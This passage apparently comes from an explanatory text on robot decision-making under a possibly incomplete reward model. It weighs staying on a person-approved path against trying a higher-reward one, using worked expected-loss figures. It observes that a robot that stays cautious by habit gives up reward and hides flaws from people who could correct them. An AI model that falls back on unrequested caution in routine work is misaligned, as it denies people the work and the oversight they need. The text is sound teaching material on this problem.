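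The robot can be usefully cautious only if it has some reason to think one path is less risky than another. A path the person has watched and accepted is a reasonable candidate for the safer one. Suppose this path has a modelled reward of 2 and a new one has 2.5. If there is a 5% chance that a missing feature makes the new path 4 worse, the expected loss is 0.2 and the new path is still better. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 and the robot should stay with the familiar path. This calculation requires the chance of a missing feature and the size of the loss, but not the chance that the person can name the feature.

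Caution therefore makes sense when nobody is available to answer, when the person probably couldn't explain the problem, or when one mistake could cause lasting harm, such as a burn. For routine work, asking may be better, because staying with the familiar path gives up 0.5 of modelled reward on each task, or 5 over ten tasks, while the person has to answer the question only once.

A cautious robot also gives people fewer chances to notice what is missing. If it always uses the accepted path, the person never sees it carry the mug high and has no reason to push the arm down. The problem may then appear only when something blocks that path and the robot has to choose another.
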